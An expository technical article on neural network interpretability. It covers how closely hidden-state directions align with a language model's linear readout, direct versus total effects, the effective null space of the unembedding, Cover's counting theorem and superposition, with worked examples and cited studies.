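# How neural networks compute in directions weakly aligned with their outputs

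## The linear readout and the question it raises

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them using weights learned in training, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, and outputs the resulting list. The list at any point between the input and the output is called the network's *hidden state*. In a large language model, it contains several thousand numbers.

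In many networks, each output is a weighted sum of the values in the final hidden state, with no nonlinearity after it. This last map is called the *linear readout*. Its weights are enough to calculate which changes to the final state would move the output. Most changes would barely move it, which raises the question of what the parts of the state with little effect on the output are for.

### Directions, cosines and readouts

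A hidden state with $d$ numbers can be treated as a point $h$ in $d$-dimensional space. A *direction* is a vector $v$ of length one, and the amount of $h$ along $v$ is the dot product $v \cdot h = v_1h_1 + \dots + v_dh_d$. The *cosine* between two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 when they are opposite.

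A readout with a single output has a weight vector $w$ and computes $y = w \cdot h$, perhaps plus a constant. If the state moves a distance $\epsilon$ along $v$, the output changes by

$$\epsilon\,(w \cdot v) = \epsilon\,\lVert w \rVert \cos(v, w).$$

That cosine is the *readout alignment* of $v$, and it alone determines how far a step of a given size along $v$ moves the output. A *weakly aligned direction* is one whose cosine is near the level expected by chance. That level is tiny in a large space, because a random direction typically has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ with any given $w$, or 0.016 when $d$ is 4,096.

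Neuroscientists use the same picture for populations of neurons, with one axis for each neuron's activity. In *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, Ostojic and Fusi (2023) describe the readout vectors as the directions the outputs are sensitive to. They describe the directions orthogonal to these as output-null, or "private" to the layer.

### The readout of a language model

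A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, called the *residual stream*, at each token position. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that this vector starts as an embedding of the token, and that each layer then adds to it twice. The attention heads add information drawn from the current position and earlier ones, and then a feed-forward block (often called an MLP) adds the result of a nonlinear computation on the current position alone. The final state is therefore the sum of the embedding and everything the components have added. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) likewise states, as a formal proposition, that the stream is the only channel between components and that each component takes the sum of all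 earlier updates as its input.

In a language model, the readout is the *unembedding matrix*, which has one row $u_i$, or readout direction, for each token in the vocabulary. The score of token $i$, its *logit*, is the dot product $u_i \cdot h$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so the relevant direction for explaining why a model preferred "Mary" to "John" is $u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}$.

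Even a direction with zero alignment to the unembedding can make a model less confident, because most models normalise the state just before the unembedding. The common method, RMSNorm, divides $h$ by its root-mean-square size $\sigma(h)$ and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. An analyst can fold the gains into the rows $u_i$, but $\sigma$ depends on every coordinate, so the map from state to logits is linear only while $\sigma$ stays fixed. If a component adds a large vector orthogonal to every row of the unembedding, and this doubles $\sigma$, all logits halve. The ranking of tokens stays the same, but a lead of 4 logits (odds of about 55 to 1) shrinks to 2 (about 7 to 1).

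### Exclusive-or, worked in full

Exclusive-or is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. If we code true as +1 and false as −1, the target output is +1 when the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ and −1 when they match.

No linear readout of $(x_1, x_2)$ can do this, even if only the sign has to be right. Let $y = ax_1 + bx_2 + c$. For the two matching cases, $y$ must be negative, so $a + b + c < 0$ and $-a - b + c < 0$, and adding these gives $c < 0$. For the two differing cases, $y$ must be positive, so $a - b + c > 0$ and $-a + b + c > 0$, and adding these gives $c > 0$, which contradicts $c < 0$.

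An earlier layer can write the product $x_1x_2$ into a third coordinate using two units that each output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. One unit receives $x_1 + x_2$ and the other receives $-x_1 - x_2$. The sum of their outputs minus 1 equals $x_1x_2$ in all four cases. The readout $w = (0, 0, -1)$ then gives $y = -x_1x_2$, which is exclusive-or. The $x_1$ and $x_2$ directions have a readout alignment of zero, even though the answer depends only on $x_1$ and $x_2$.

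The zeros are not a lucky choice of weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the general result: over equally likely ±1 inputs, products of different sets of coordinates are orthogonal functions, and every function of the inputs has exactly one expansion in terms of them. For exclusive-or that expansion is $-x_1x_2$, with no $x_1$ or $x_2$ term. (A readout that only had to get the sign right could afford a little weight on $x_1$.)

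These alignments depend on how the inputs are coded. *Copula Representations and Error Surface Projections for the Exclusive Or Problem* (2019) works the same problem with inputs of 0 and 1. Linear regression on the two inputs alone returns 0.5 for every case, but adding their product gives the exact function, $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$. The readout is now $(1, 1, -2)$, and the $x_1$ direction has an alignment of about 0.41, up from zero under the earlier coding, although the function and the information in the state are the same. Rotating the space preserves cosines, but stretching or shearing it can change them, so an alignment describes how a particular network has laid out its variables, and only indirectly what it computes.

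### Variance, alignment and causal importance

The example also distinguishes three properties that are easy to confuse: how much activity varies along a direction, how closely the direction is aligned with the readout, and how much the output depends on it. A slightly modified toy network, again with ±1 coding, shows the difference. It stores $x_1$ at ten times its size, and the layer that forms the product divides by ten first. It also has an added coordinate $10n$, where $n$ is a random ±1 that no later step uses. The readout still has weight only on the product.

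| Coordinate | Variance | Cosine with readout | Change in output if its sign flips before the product is formed | Change if it flips afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10x_1$ | 100 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| $x_1x_2$ | 1 | −1 | not yet present | 2 |
| $10n$ | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rows for $10x_1$ and $10n$ have the same variance and alignment, so those two measurements can't show that $10x_1$ is half the computation and $10n$ is irrelevant to it. These are also the two largest *principal components* (orthogonal directions ranked by how much the activity varies along them), and together they hold 99% of the variance. An analyst who kept only those two would lose the output entirely. High alignment doesn't guarantee that a coordinate matters either. A readout may put a large weight on a coordinate that never varies, in which case that coordinate explains none of the differences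 between outputs.

The last two columns of the table show how influence on the answer changes during the computation. The $x_1$ direction determines the answer until the network computes the product, and has no influence afterwards. An experimenter who intervened only at the final state would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use this direction.

### Direct and total effects

Those two columns are a small example of a distinction that *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines for language models. The *total effect* of a component is the change in output when an experimenter alters the component's activity and lets everything downstream respond. The *direct effect* is the change when the experimenter makes the same alteration but holds every other component at its original value. The *indirect effect* is the part of the change that passes through the other components.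 If the normalisation factor stays fixed, the direct effect on a token's logit is, up to scale, the dot product of the change in activity (the new value minus the original one) with that token's readout direction. Alignment therefore describes direct effects. In the toy network, flipping $x_1$ early has a direct effect of zero and a total effect of 2.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the ordinary derivative of an output with respect to activity in an early layer mixes the effects of direct and indirect routes. In a residual stream, a direct route may skip many layers.

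In real models, a layer's total effect on the output can be much larger than its direct effect. McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of one layer at a time in a seven-billion-parameter model while it completed factual statements. Early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect. Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, found a similar pattern in Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model. They gave it multiple-choice questions under different personas, such as a good student or a bad one, then copied activity from a run with one persona into a run with another. Copying the early feed-forward layers shifted the answers noticeably, although only feed-forward layers near the end of the network had any direct effect. Most of the early layers' influence came from the first layer, at the position of the persona word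 itself. They propose that attention heads in the middle layers then draw on the information at that position.

This is good evidence that direct effects miss a lot, but weaker evidence that components write in directions weakly aligned with the output. A component at an earlier token position has no direct effect on the final prediction, whatever direction it writes in, because only attention can carry its contribution to the final position. A direct effect of zero therefore does not show that the direction was weakly aligned, so direct effect and alignment need to be measured separately.

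A component's direct effect can also be larger than its total effect. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where certain attention heads raise the logit of "Mary". They damaged ten of these heads in Pythia-410M by storing their weights at low precision. The heads' direct contribution to Mary's lead over John fell by 1.70 logits, but the lead itself fell by only 0.54. The difference came from other heads that normally lower the favoured name's logit and now lowered it less, from changes in the remaining components, and from the final normalisation. The size of this correction varies with the model. When the team instead silenced heads until the direct loss was 0.5 logits, the lead rose by about 0.05 logits in the 410-million-parameter model and fell by about 0.38 in the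 12-billion-parameter model.

### The question

Can most of a network's computation lie in weakly aligned directions, and what does an analyst miss by studying only the aligned ones?

The part of the final state aligned with the readout determines the output, apart from normalisation, but it doesn't show how the network computed that output. The state affects the logits only through the readout, so, as McGrath and colleagues note, every change in the logits eventually occurs through some direct effect. In the exclusive-or example, an analyst who looked only at the product coordinate would find that it always matches the answer with its sign reversed. They could not tell whether the network had compared two inputs or received the answer from somewhere else, and they could not predict what would happen if $x_1$ were corrupted on the way in.

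Worse, they might misread the components that do the comparing. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) warns that applying the unembedding to a component that acts mainly through later ones captures a side effect and gives an illusory interpretation. Many components matter because they determine which positions a later attention head attends to, and we can learn little about that from a list of the tokens they promote.

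The toy network shows only that such a thing is possible. Whether trained networks compute this way, and to what extent, is an empirical question that two fields took up separately. In neuroscience, the linear readout is itself a conjecture. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (2021) describes linear readout from one brain area to the next as a dominant hypothesis, but notes that direct evidence for orthogonal linear decoders in the brain is lacking. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* describes an exclusive-or experiment in which the rewarded direction depends on whether two cues match. A linear decoder cannot recover that direction from cells that each carry one cue, but it can from cells that respond to the combination. The paper also allows that brains may decode nonlinearly, in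 which case the single-cue cells would be enough. Work on recurrent networks, whose state feeds back into itself over time, then asked whether the largest activity aligns with the output at all, and *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2023) named the two cases "aligned" and "oblique".

In a transformer, the readout is part of the architecture, so we can inspect its weights directly. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) asks nearly the same question as above, namely how much of what the residual stream carries is needed to produce the logits. After studying eighteen models, Guda concludes that the part weakly aligned with the readout is essential to the computation, and that tests based only on outputs will underestimate what happens there.

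To check a claim like that, an analyst must first choose a reference, because a direction orthogonal to one token's row may align closely with another's. The analyst then measures the alignment against chance and compares it with variance, to avoid mistaking large activity for important activity. A *linear probe*, a linear classifier or regression trained on hidden states, can then show what information a direction carries. A probe would find $n$ in the toy network as easily as $x_1$, so the analyst must also intervene, at more than one layer and token position, because the same direction can determine the output at one and have no effect at another. All these steps are needed before the analyst can reasonably judge whether an explanation built from output-aligned components captures what the network does.

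## Measuring how closely a direction is aligned with the output

The *readout alignment* of a direction depends on which readout direction is used as the reference. A language model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has many possible references: 128,000 unembedding rows, about eight billion differences between two rows, and a gradient of the output that changes with every input. The same direction can score 0.3 against one of these and 0.01 against another. A reported alignment is therefore hard to interpret without its reference and the score that a random direction would get.

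### Preparing the rows

The rows of the unembedding matrix share a common part that has no effect on the prediction. Row $i$ can be written as $\bar u + c_i$, where $\bar u$ is the average of all the rows. When the state moves by $\delta$, the logit of token $i$ changes by $\bar u \cdot \delta + c_i \cdot \delta$. The first term is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax and only $c_i$ affects the probabilities. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) lists as a known fact that subtracting the average row from every row leaves a model's probabilities, loss and gradients unchanged.

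The part that unembedding rows share can be large. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.518 between the rows and their mean. A direction along that mean would look strongly aligned with a typical token, even though moving along it changes no token's probability. Two rows with nothing else in common would still have a cosine of about 0.27 (0.518 squared).

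The raw rows also leave out the gains of the final normalisation. For example, if a row is $(1, 1)$ and the gains are 1 and 0.01, the second coordinate has a cosine of 0.71 with the raw row, but the logit barely depends on it. Multiplying each entry of the row by its gain gives $(1, 0.01)$, and the cosine falls to 0.01. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) makes both corrections, and a third for models that use LayerNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the coordinates, so adding the same amount to every coordinate has no effect, and Xu removes that direction from the state. We write $w_i$ for the centred, gain-adjusted rows.

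### Choosing a readout direction

The simplest reference is the row $w_i$ for one token. It gives the direct effect on that token's logit but not on the logits of competing tokens. A direction that raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally can have a high cosine with the row for "Mary" and no effect on the choice between the two names.

Using the difference $w_{\text{Mary}} - w_{\text{John}}$ fixes this, but requires knowing in advance which tokens to contrast. An intervention that makes the model output "the" instead of either name may not change this difference.

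A reference for the whole vocabulary comes from the singular value decomposition of the matrix $W$ whose rows are the $w_i$. The decomposition gives $d$ orthonormal directions $v_1, \dots, v_d$ of the state, each with a singular value $\sigma_k$, ranked from largest to smallest. A unit step along $v_k$ moves the list of logits a distance $\sigma_k$, and

$$\sigma_k^2 = \sum_i (w_i \cdot v_k)^2.$$

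The rows as a whole therefore vary a lot along a leading singular direction. But the sum counts every token equally, and almost all tokens are implausible in any given context. In Xu's example, "She poured the milk into the", the prediction depends on the difference between "cup" and "glass" and hardly at all on the other tokens.

The local gradient takes plausibility into account. With the normalisation scale held fixed, the log-probability of token $i$ increases fastest along

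$$w_i - \sum_j p_j w_j,$$

which is the token's row minus the average row weighted by the model's current probabilities. If the scale is allowed to vary, the part of this vector that points along the state itself also drops out, because lengthening the whole state changes nothing once RMSNorm has divided by its size. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) uses this reference for four-way multiple-choice questions. To first order, at most four dimensions of the state can affect the four answer logits, out of 2,047 to 4,095 in the models it covers.

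The gradient is exact only for small steps on one input, and it changes from prompt to prompt. A gradient taken at an earlier layer also includes the effects of every path through later layers, so it measures more than alignment with the readout. The Jacobian lens is based on averaging such gradients over many inputs. A row difference or a gradient is the natural reference for explaining one choice, but a claim that a direction is weakly aligned with the output in general should be checked against the whole matrix.

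### What chance produces

The cosine between a fixed readout direction and a random unit vector $q$ in $d$ dimensions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$. Every orientation of $q$ is equally likely, so we can rotate the axes until the readout direction is the first one. The cosine is then $q_1$. The squares $q_1^2, \dots, q_d^2$ sum to 1 and have the same expected value, which must be $1/d$. Because the cosine averages zero, $1/d$ is its variance. *Vision Hopfield Memory Networks for Image Recognition* (2026) gives a proof by the same symmetry.

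This gives the earlier figure of 0.016 for $d = 4{,}096$. At $d = 768$, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, the standard deviation is 0.036. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the exact distribution and its normal approximation, and states that over 99.7% of random pairs have a cosine similarity within 0.108 of zero.

This is the right yardstick for a reference chosen beforehand. If an analyst searches the whole vocabulary for the row that best matches a direction, chance does much better. For a random direction, the probability of a cosine above $t$ with any one row is roughly $e^{-dt^2/2}$. Among $V$ rows we expect about one such match when $V e^{-dt^2/2} = 1$, which gives

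$$t \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln V}{d}}.$$

With $V = 128{,}000$ and $d = 4{,}096$, this is 0.076, nearly five times the standard deviation for a single row. A cosine of 0.07 between a direction and its best-matching token is therefore no evidence that the direction is about that token.

Searching all pairs among $n$ random vectors in $d$ dimensions raises the largest cosine similarity expected by chance further, to about $\sqrt{4 \ln n / d}$, because there are about $n^2/2$ pairs. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) develops the theory of these extreme angles. *Outperforming Word2Vec on Analogy Tasks with Random Projections* (2014) restates the consequence that even the most extreme angles approach 90° as the dimension grows, provided $\ln n$ grows more slowly than $d$.

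Real rows aren't random, so it is better to measure the chance level than to calculate it. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, compared random directions with the actual rows of a model with $d = 768$ and $V = 50{,}257$. A direction's highest cosine with any row was typically 0.143, while the formula gives 0.168. Most of the gap arises because the formula's result is about 10% too high at these sizes. The rest is probably because some rows resemble one another, so a random direction has fewer distinct rows to match.

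### Most directions are weakly aligned by arithmetic

Let $v_1, \dots, v_d$ be any orthonormal basis of the state space and $w$ a readout vector of length one. Since the basis spans the space, $w = \sum_k (w \cdot v_k)\, v_k$. Taking the squared length of both sides, and using the fact that the basis vectors are orthogonal, gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{d} (w \cdot v_k)^2 = 1.$$

The squared cosines between an output direction and the directions in an orthonormal basis sum to 1. At most ten basis directions can therefore have a squared cosine of 0.1 or more (a cosine of about 0.32), and at most a hundred can have a cosine of 0.1 or more. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, at least 3,996 basis directions have a cosine below 0.1 with any given output direction. This is true whether or not the network has been trained, and however well it performs.

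Principal components are orthonormal, so the identity applies to them. Finding that most of them are weakly aligned with one token or one decision therefore gives no information about how the network computes. Measuring which of the weakly aligned directions carry activity, and whether later layers use that activity, could be informative.

This limit does not apply to sets of directions that outnumber the dimensions. A model can have tens of thousands of neurons, each writing along its own direction, and these directions could all have a cosine of 0.32 with the same readout vector. If such directions are weakly aligned anyway, their weak alignment is a property of the trained network rather than a mathematical necessity.

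### How weak alignments add up

A direction with a small cosine can still matter in company. Take 4,000 orthonormal directions, each with a cosine of 0.0158 to a readout vector of length one, and let the state have a coefficient of 0.1 along each. One direction moves the logit by 0.00158. If all the signs agree, together they move it by

$$4{,}000 \times 0.0158 \times 0.1 \approx 6.3,$$

which multiplies the odds by about 550. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical total is $\sqrt{4{,}000} \times 0.00158 \approx 0.1$.

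In the first case, the state is parallel to the readout vector, even though each direction that makes it up is only weakly aligned with that vector. Since 0.0158 is $1/\sqrt{4{,}000}$, the 4,000 squared cosines sum to 1, and adding the directions with equal coefficients and matching signs gives the readout vector, scaled up to length 6.3. An analyst who discards directions one at a time because their cosines are low could discard all the directions that produce the output.

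Trained models show a milder effect. Oskin studied single feed-forward neurons and single channels of attention heads. Each of these components adds a fixed vector, its *write column*, to the residual stream, scaled by how strongly it fires. For components that contribute to a prediction, Oskin measured the cosine between what they wrote and the readout direction of the predicted token. The cosine was 0.07 for a typical component and about 0.16 for the strongest. Adding the writes in order of contribution raised it to 0.45. The individual writes were almost orthogonal to each other, with an average cosine of 0.004. The same sums had a cosine near zero with the readout direction of a different prediction's token, so a general drift towards readout directions is an unlikely explanation.

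A score of 0.07 is about two standard deviations from zero at this width, so it is noticeable if the target was chosen beforehand. But it is only half of the 0.143 that a random direction scores against its best match in the vocabulary, so searching the vocabulary would have missed every typical contributor.

Contributions also cancel one another. Across the 18 models in the same study, the contributions pushing against the predicted token were a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour. The number of relevant components therefore depends heavily on whether the total is net or ignores signs. In the main model, 53 of 46,080 components account for 90% of the net push towards a typical confident prediction, but reaching 90% of the total with signs ignored takes 23,971. Neither count includes a component that acts only by changing what later components do. When Oskin removed the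 top contributors, the target logit fell by only 42% to 50% of their summed contributions, because the remaining components partly compensated.

### The effective null space

A direction is in the exact null space of the readout if moving along it changes no logit, which means it is orthogonal to every row of the readout matrix. Each row imposes one linear equation on the direction's $d$ coordinates, and only the zero vector satisfies $d$ independent equations. With a vocabulary of 128,000 and a state of 4,096 dimensions, there are far more equations than unknowns. Unless training has pushed all the rows into a smaller subspace, the only directions in the exact null space are those that centring and normalisation remove.

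The matrix may still shrink some directions almost to nothing, and these make up its *effective null space*. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define this space as the span of the last $k$ singular directions. In GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, the singular values drop sharply to near zero at about the 755th, so $k = 12$ is a natural choice. Certain neurons in the model's last layer write almost entirely into this space. For the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, the team used $k = 40$, about 1% of the dimensions.

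*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) sets the boundary further out. It splits the singular directions of Llama 2 models into 20 equal bands and calls the last band, the 5% with the smallest singular values, "dark". Xu used the same division, after centring, on ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. Singular values did not drop sharply at the edge of the last band, and the largest one inside it was within 0.3% of the smallest one outside. The mean squared singular value in the band was 0.31 to 0.41 times the average over all directions, so a step there still moves the logits roughly 60% as far as a step of the same size in a typical direction. Only the Qwen models had near-zero singular values, two or three each, where the gain on a few coordinates is close to zero. The last 5% is therefore a poor approximation of a null space in these models.

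A small change in the logits may change the prediction a lot. On 1,024 documents, Xu replaced the part of the final state in the last band with its average over other documents, and compared the effect with that of random changes of the same length. The replacement changed the logits less than the random changes did, but it changed the predicted probabilities several times as much on average. It changed the most probable token in 25% to 48% of documents, compared with 10% to 29% for the random changes.

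The rows of the leading candidates explain this. In each document, Xu took the difference between the rows of the two most probable tokens and measured how much of its squared length fell in the last band. The average share was several times the 5% expected of a random direction. Competing tokens differ along directions in which the vocabulary as a whole varies little. The effect is uneven. The median document had almost no loss beyond that caused by random changes, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the extra loss. Still, the effect rules out the singular value as a measure of how much a direction matters to a prediction.

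### Where layers write

Oskin also tested whether components write towards individual tokens, using six transformers with the GPT-2 Small architecture (12 layers, width 768). The models were trained on the same web text and differed only in their feed-forward units. For every write column, Oskin took the highest cosine with any single centred row and compared it with the score of a random direction. In the first two thirds of the depth, the median column scored within 0.008 of chance in every model, except in the ReLU model's early attention, where it scored 0.021 above chance. The table gives the median best cosine in the last third for four of the models.

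| Activation function | Random direction | Late feed-forward columns | Late attention columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU (standard) | 0.143 | 0.149 | 0.148 |
| Sigmoid | 0.143 | 0.174 | 0.169 |
| Softplus | 0.141 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| ReLU | 0.141 | 0.163 | 0.168 |

The last third scores above chance in all the models, but only barely in the standard model. The state entering the final normalisation scores 0.249, which shows that the measure can detect alignment where it exists.

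These medians describe typical columns, including ones the model rarely uses. When Oskin weighted the columns of each attention head by how strongly they fired, the median head in the first layer of the standard model scored 0.374, far above chance. The residual stream there holds little besides the embedding of the current token, and this model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Early layers can therefore write in directions aligned with the row of a token the model has just read, so this alignment doesn't show that the model is about to predict that token.

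A write that slightly promotes a whole class of tokens, such as negated auxiliaries, can also have a low best cosine. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026), a companion study of similar 12-layer models, used a measure that would detect such a write. It converted each layer's write into logits and measured the angle between these and the model's final logits. Attention writes stayed between 75° and 96° at every layer. Feed-forward writes stayed near 85° through most of the network, then fell to about 55° at the end, a cosine of 0.57.

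Every write passes through the same matrix, so the chance level for such angles depends on that matrix's singular values $\sigma_k$ and is not simply $1/\sqrt{V}$. For two random states, the standard deviation of the cosine between their logits is about $\sqrt{\sum_k \sigma_k^4} \big/ \sum_k \sigma_k^2$. If the squared singular values were concentrated in the equivalent of 100 equal directions, this standard deviation would be 0.1, or about 6° from a right angle. The late feed-forward swing is far outside that range, but most of the attention angles would be within it. In the table above, by contrast, late attention columns exceed chance by at least about as much as late feed-forward columns. The two studies therefore agree only that writing towards the output happens mainly late in the network.

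The unembedding is the wrong reference for finding out what the earlier writes do. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin tested whether a component's write predicts its influence on a later component. Scoring the write through the unembedding and the later component in its own layer's terms gave a correlation of −0.02. Scoring both in the later component's terms gave +0.28.

### Where concepts sit in the unembedding spectrum

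A write column belongs to one component, but a concept such as plural or past tense may involve many. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, located 27 concepts in the unembedding spectrum of 17 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each concept, they used pairs of words, such as a country and its capital or a verb and its past tense. They ran each word through the model on its own, subtracted one word's final-layer state from the other's, and averaged the differences over pairs to get a concept direction.

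They then ranked the directions of the state from most to least by how much the unembedding rows vary along them, and measured what share of the total variance the top directions held once they covered half of the concept direction's squared length. For a random direction, that share is 76% on average over the models. For the concept directions it was 93%, so half of their squared length lay in directions that together held only 7% of the variance.

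The pattern held in 14 of the 17 models, where the gap between concept and random directions was at least 0.078. The gap was about zero in the two Llama 3.2 models and reversed in OLMoE, where concept directions reached the halfway point earlier than random ones. Nine of the 17 models come from the Qwen family, which had some of the largest gaps and raises the average.

Subtracting paired states cancels whatever the two words share, which could produce such a result artificially. Acharya and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with linear probes and sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split activity into many rarely active features. They summarised each result as a signed area that is negative when a direction leans towards the quiet end. Every method gave negative scores, but random directions also scored below zero. In Qwen2.5-3B the probe directions scored −0.185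 and random directions −0.175, a difference too small to add much support. The comparison with random directions in the main analysis is better evidence than the tiny p-values for these scores.

The rows themselves gave the opposite result. In four models, the team averaged the row differences for the same kinds of word pairs. These averages leaned towards the high-variance end (about +0.07), while differences between random pairs of rows scored about −0.10. The negative score for random pairs may be largely because the team did not centre the rows. The mean row then counts towards the variance but cancels in every difference, and if it held a fifth of the variance, that alone would give −0.10. This does not explain the contrast between concept pairs and random pairs, since the mean row cancels in both.

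This result need not conflict with Xu's finding that the two leading candidates differ along the quietest directions, because the two studies measured different things. Xu used the difference between two specific tokens competing in a given context, with centred rows and the gain folded in. Acharya and colleagues averaged the differences over many pairs, which keeps what the difference between "king" and "queen" shares with the difference between "uncle" and "aunt" and removes what is peculiar to each pair. A model may well separate broad categories along loud directions while using quiet ones to separate closely competing tokens.

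The proposed explanation for why concepts lie in quiet directions is that grammar occupies the loud ones, where a disturbance does more damage. The evidence is mixed. Classifiers predicted parts of speech better from the top tenth of directions than from the bottom tenth in six of eight models, but only by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points, and both Qwen 2.5 models showed the reverse. In two Llama models and one Gemma model, adding the loud part of a concept direction to the state harmed text prediction more than adding the quiet part, but Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B showed no such difference.

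## Why high-dimensional activity helps a linear readout

Most directions in a large state are weakly aligned with any given output simply because the state has many dimensions, but that doesn't explain why trained networks put activity along them. There are two theoretical explanations. Spreading the inputs nonlinearly over many dimensions lets a linear readout compute more functions. One state can also hold more features than it has dimensions, because a large space contains a huge number of nearly orthogonal directions.

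### Counting the functions a readout can compute

Ten on-off neurons can represent ten items if each neuron stands for one item, or 1,024 items if each item has its own pattern across all ten. The second scheme is a *distributed representation*. But a linear readout can fail even when every item has a distinct pattern, as in the earlier exclusive-or example.

In 1965 Thomas Cover calculated how much adding dimensions helps a linear readout. Suppose a linear readout of an $N$-dimensional state sorts $P$ states into two classes by the sign of its output. Of the $2^P$ possible labellings, the readout can produce $C(P, N)$. This count assumes that the states are in general position, meaning that no $N$ of them lie in a subspace of fewer than $N$ dimensions.

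Now add one more state. Each labelling that the readout could already produce extends to at least one labelling of the larger set. It extends to both if some boundary that produces it passes exactly through the new state, because a slight tilt then puts that state on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so this happens for $C(P, N-1)$ labellings. Therefore $C(P+1, N) = C(P, N) + C(P, N-1)$, and starting from $C(1, N) = 2$ we get

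$$C(P, N) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \binom{P-1}{k}.$$

For exclusive-or, the two inputs and a constant offset make three coordinates, so a linear readout can produce $C(4, 3) = 14$ of the 16 possible labellings of the four input patterns. The two it cannot produce are exclusive-or and its opposite. Adding the product of the inputs as a fourth coordinate makes all 16 possible.

For larger sets of states, the fraction of labellings a linear readout can produce rises abruptly with the number of dimensions. With 200 states, a readout from 50 dimensions can produce fewer than one in a trillion of the possible labellings. With 100 dimensions it can produce half of them, and with 150 nearly all. The extra dimensions have to come from a nonlinear step, because a linear map from 50 dimensions to 150 leaves the states in a 50-dimensional subspace.

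A single readout still uses only one direction of the expanded state. The expansion is useful when many readouts share that state. A language model, for example, computes a score for every token in its vocabulary from the final state, and thousands of its neurons take their inputs from earlier states. Each readout has its own direction, and most of the activity that the others use is weakly aligned with it.

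### Random interiors and mixed selectivity

The expansion doesn't have to be trained. In reservoir computing, engineers connect a recurrent network at random, leave those connections fixed and train only the linear readout. The units respond to different nonlinear mixtures of present and recent inputs, and a regression finds the weighted sum of their activity that best matches the target. The same network can be used for different targets by training a new readout for each, so its activity can't have been tailored to any of them.

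Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex also respond to mixtures of task variables, a property called *mixed selectivity*. Only nonlinear mixtures add dimensions, because a linear readout can already compute a weighted sum from the variables themselves. In 2013 Rigotti and colleagues analysed recordings from monkeys that had to remember sequences of objects. After removing single neurons' selectivity for one aspect of the task from the data, they could still decode that aspect from the population. They also estimated the dimensionality of the activity from the number of labellings a linear readout could produce, and found that it collapsed on trials where the animals made errors. This links high dimensionality to correct performance, but something else, such as a lapse of attention, could have caused both the collapse and the errors.

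Neural activity can occupy more dimensions without carrying more information. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* gives the example of head-direction cells, whose joint activity traces a ring that twists through many dimensions, although one variable, the animal's heading, fixes the position on it. The review also warns that embedding information in arbitrarily many dimensions can harm generalisation. Cover's formula suggests why. Once $N$ reaches $P$, a readout can fit every labelling, including random ones, so a perfect fit is no evidence of how well the readout will handle new inputs.

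### More features than dimensions

A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether a text is in French. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls a representation linear if each feature has its own direction in the state. The features themselves can be highly nonlinear functions of the input. In *superposition*, each active feature adds its direction to the state, and a state with $d$ dimensions stores more than $d$ features by using directions that are only nearly orthogonal.

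The smallest example stores two features in one dimension. The state is +1 if only the first feature is active and −1 if only the second is. One neuron outputs the state when the state is positive and zero otherwise, and a second neuron does the same with the state's sign flipped. Together, the neurons recover both features perfectly as long as the features are never active at once. If both features are active, they cancel and both neurons output zero.

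In a larger space the errors are milder. Suppose every feature has a random direction of length one and strength 1 when active, and we read a feature by taking the dot product of the state with its direction. Each of the $k$ other active features adds its cosine with that direction to the reading. These cosines average zero and have variance $1/d$, so their sum has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{k/d}.$$

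This error is called *interference*. For $k = 20$ and $d = 4{,}096$ it is 0.07, small compared with the correct reading of 1. It doesn't depend on the number of features the network stores, because inactive features add nothing to the state. Superposition therefore depends on *sparsity*, meaning only a few features are active on any one input.

The number of stored features matters when a network reads all of them at once. Suppose it stores a million features and counts each one as present when its reading exceeds 0.5. The table gives the expected number of absent features that pass this threshold when $d = 4{,}096$.

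| Other features active | Typical error on one reading | Expected false alarms in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.07 | fewer than 0.000001 |
| 50 | 0.11 | about 3 |
| 100 | 0.16 | about 700 |
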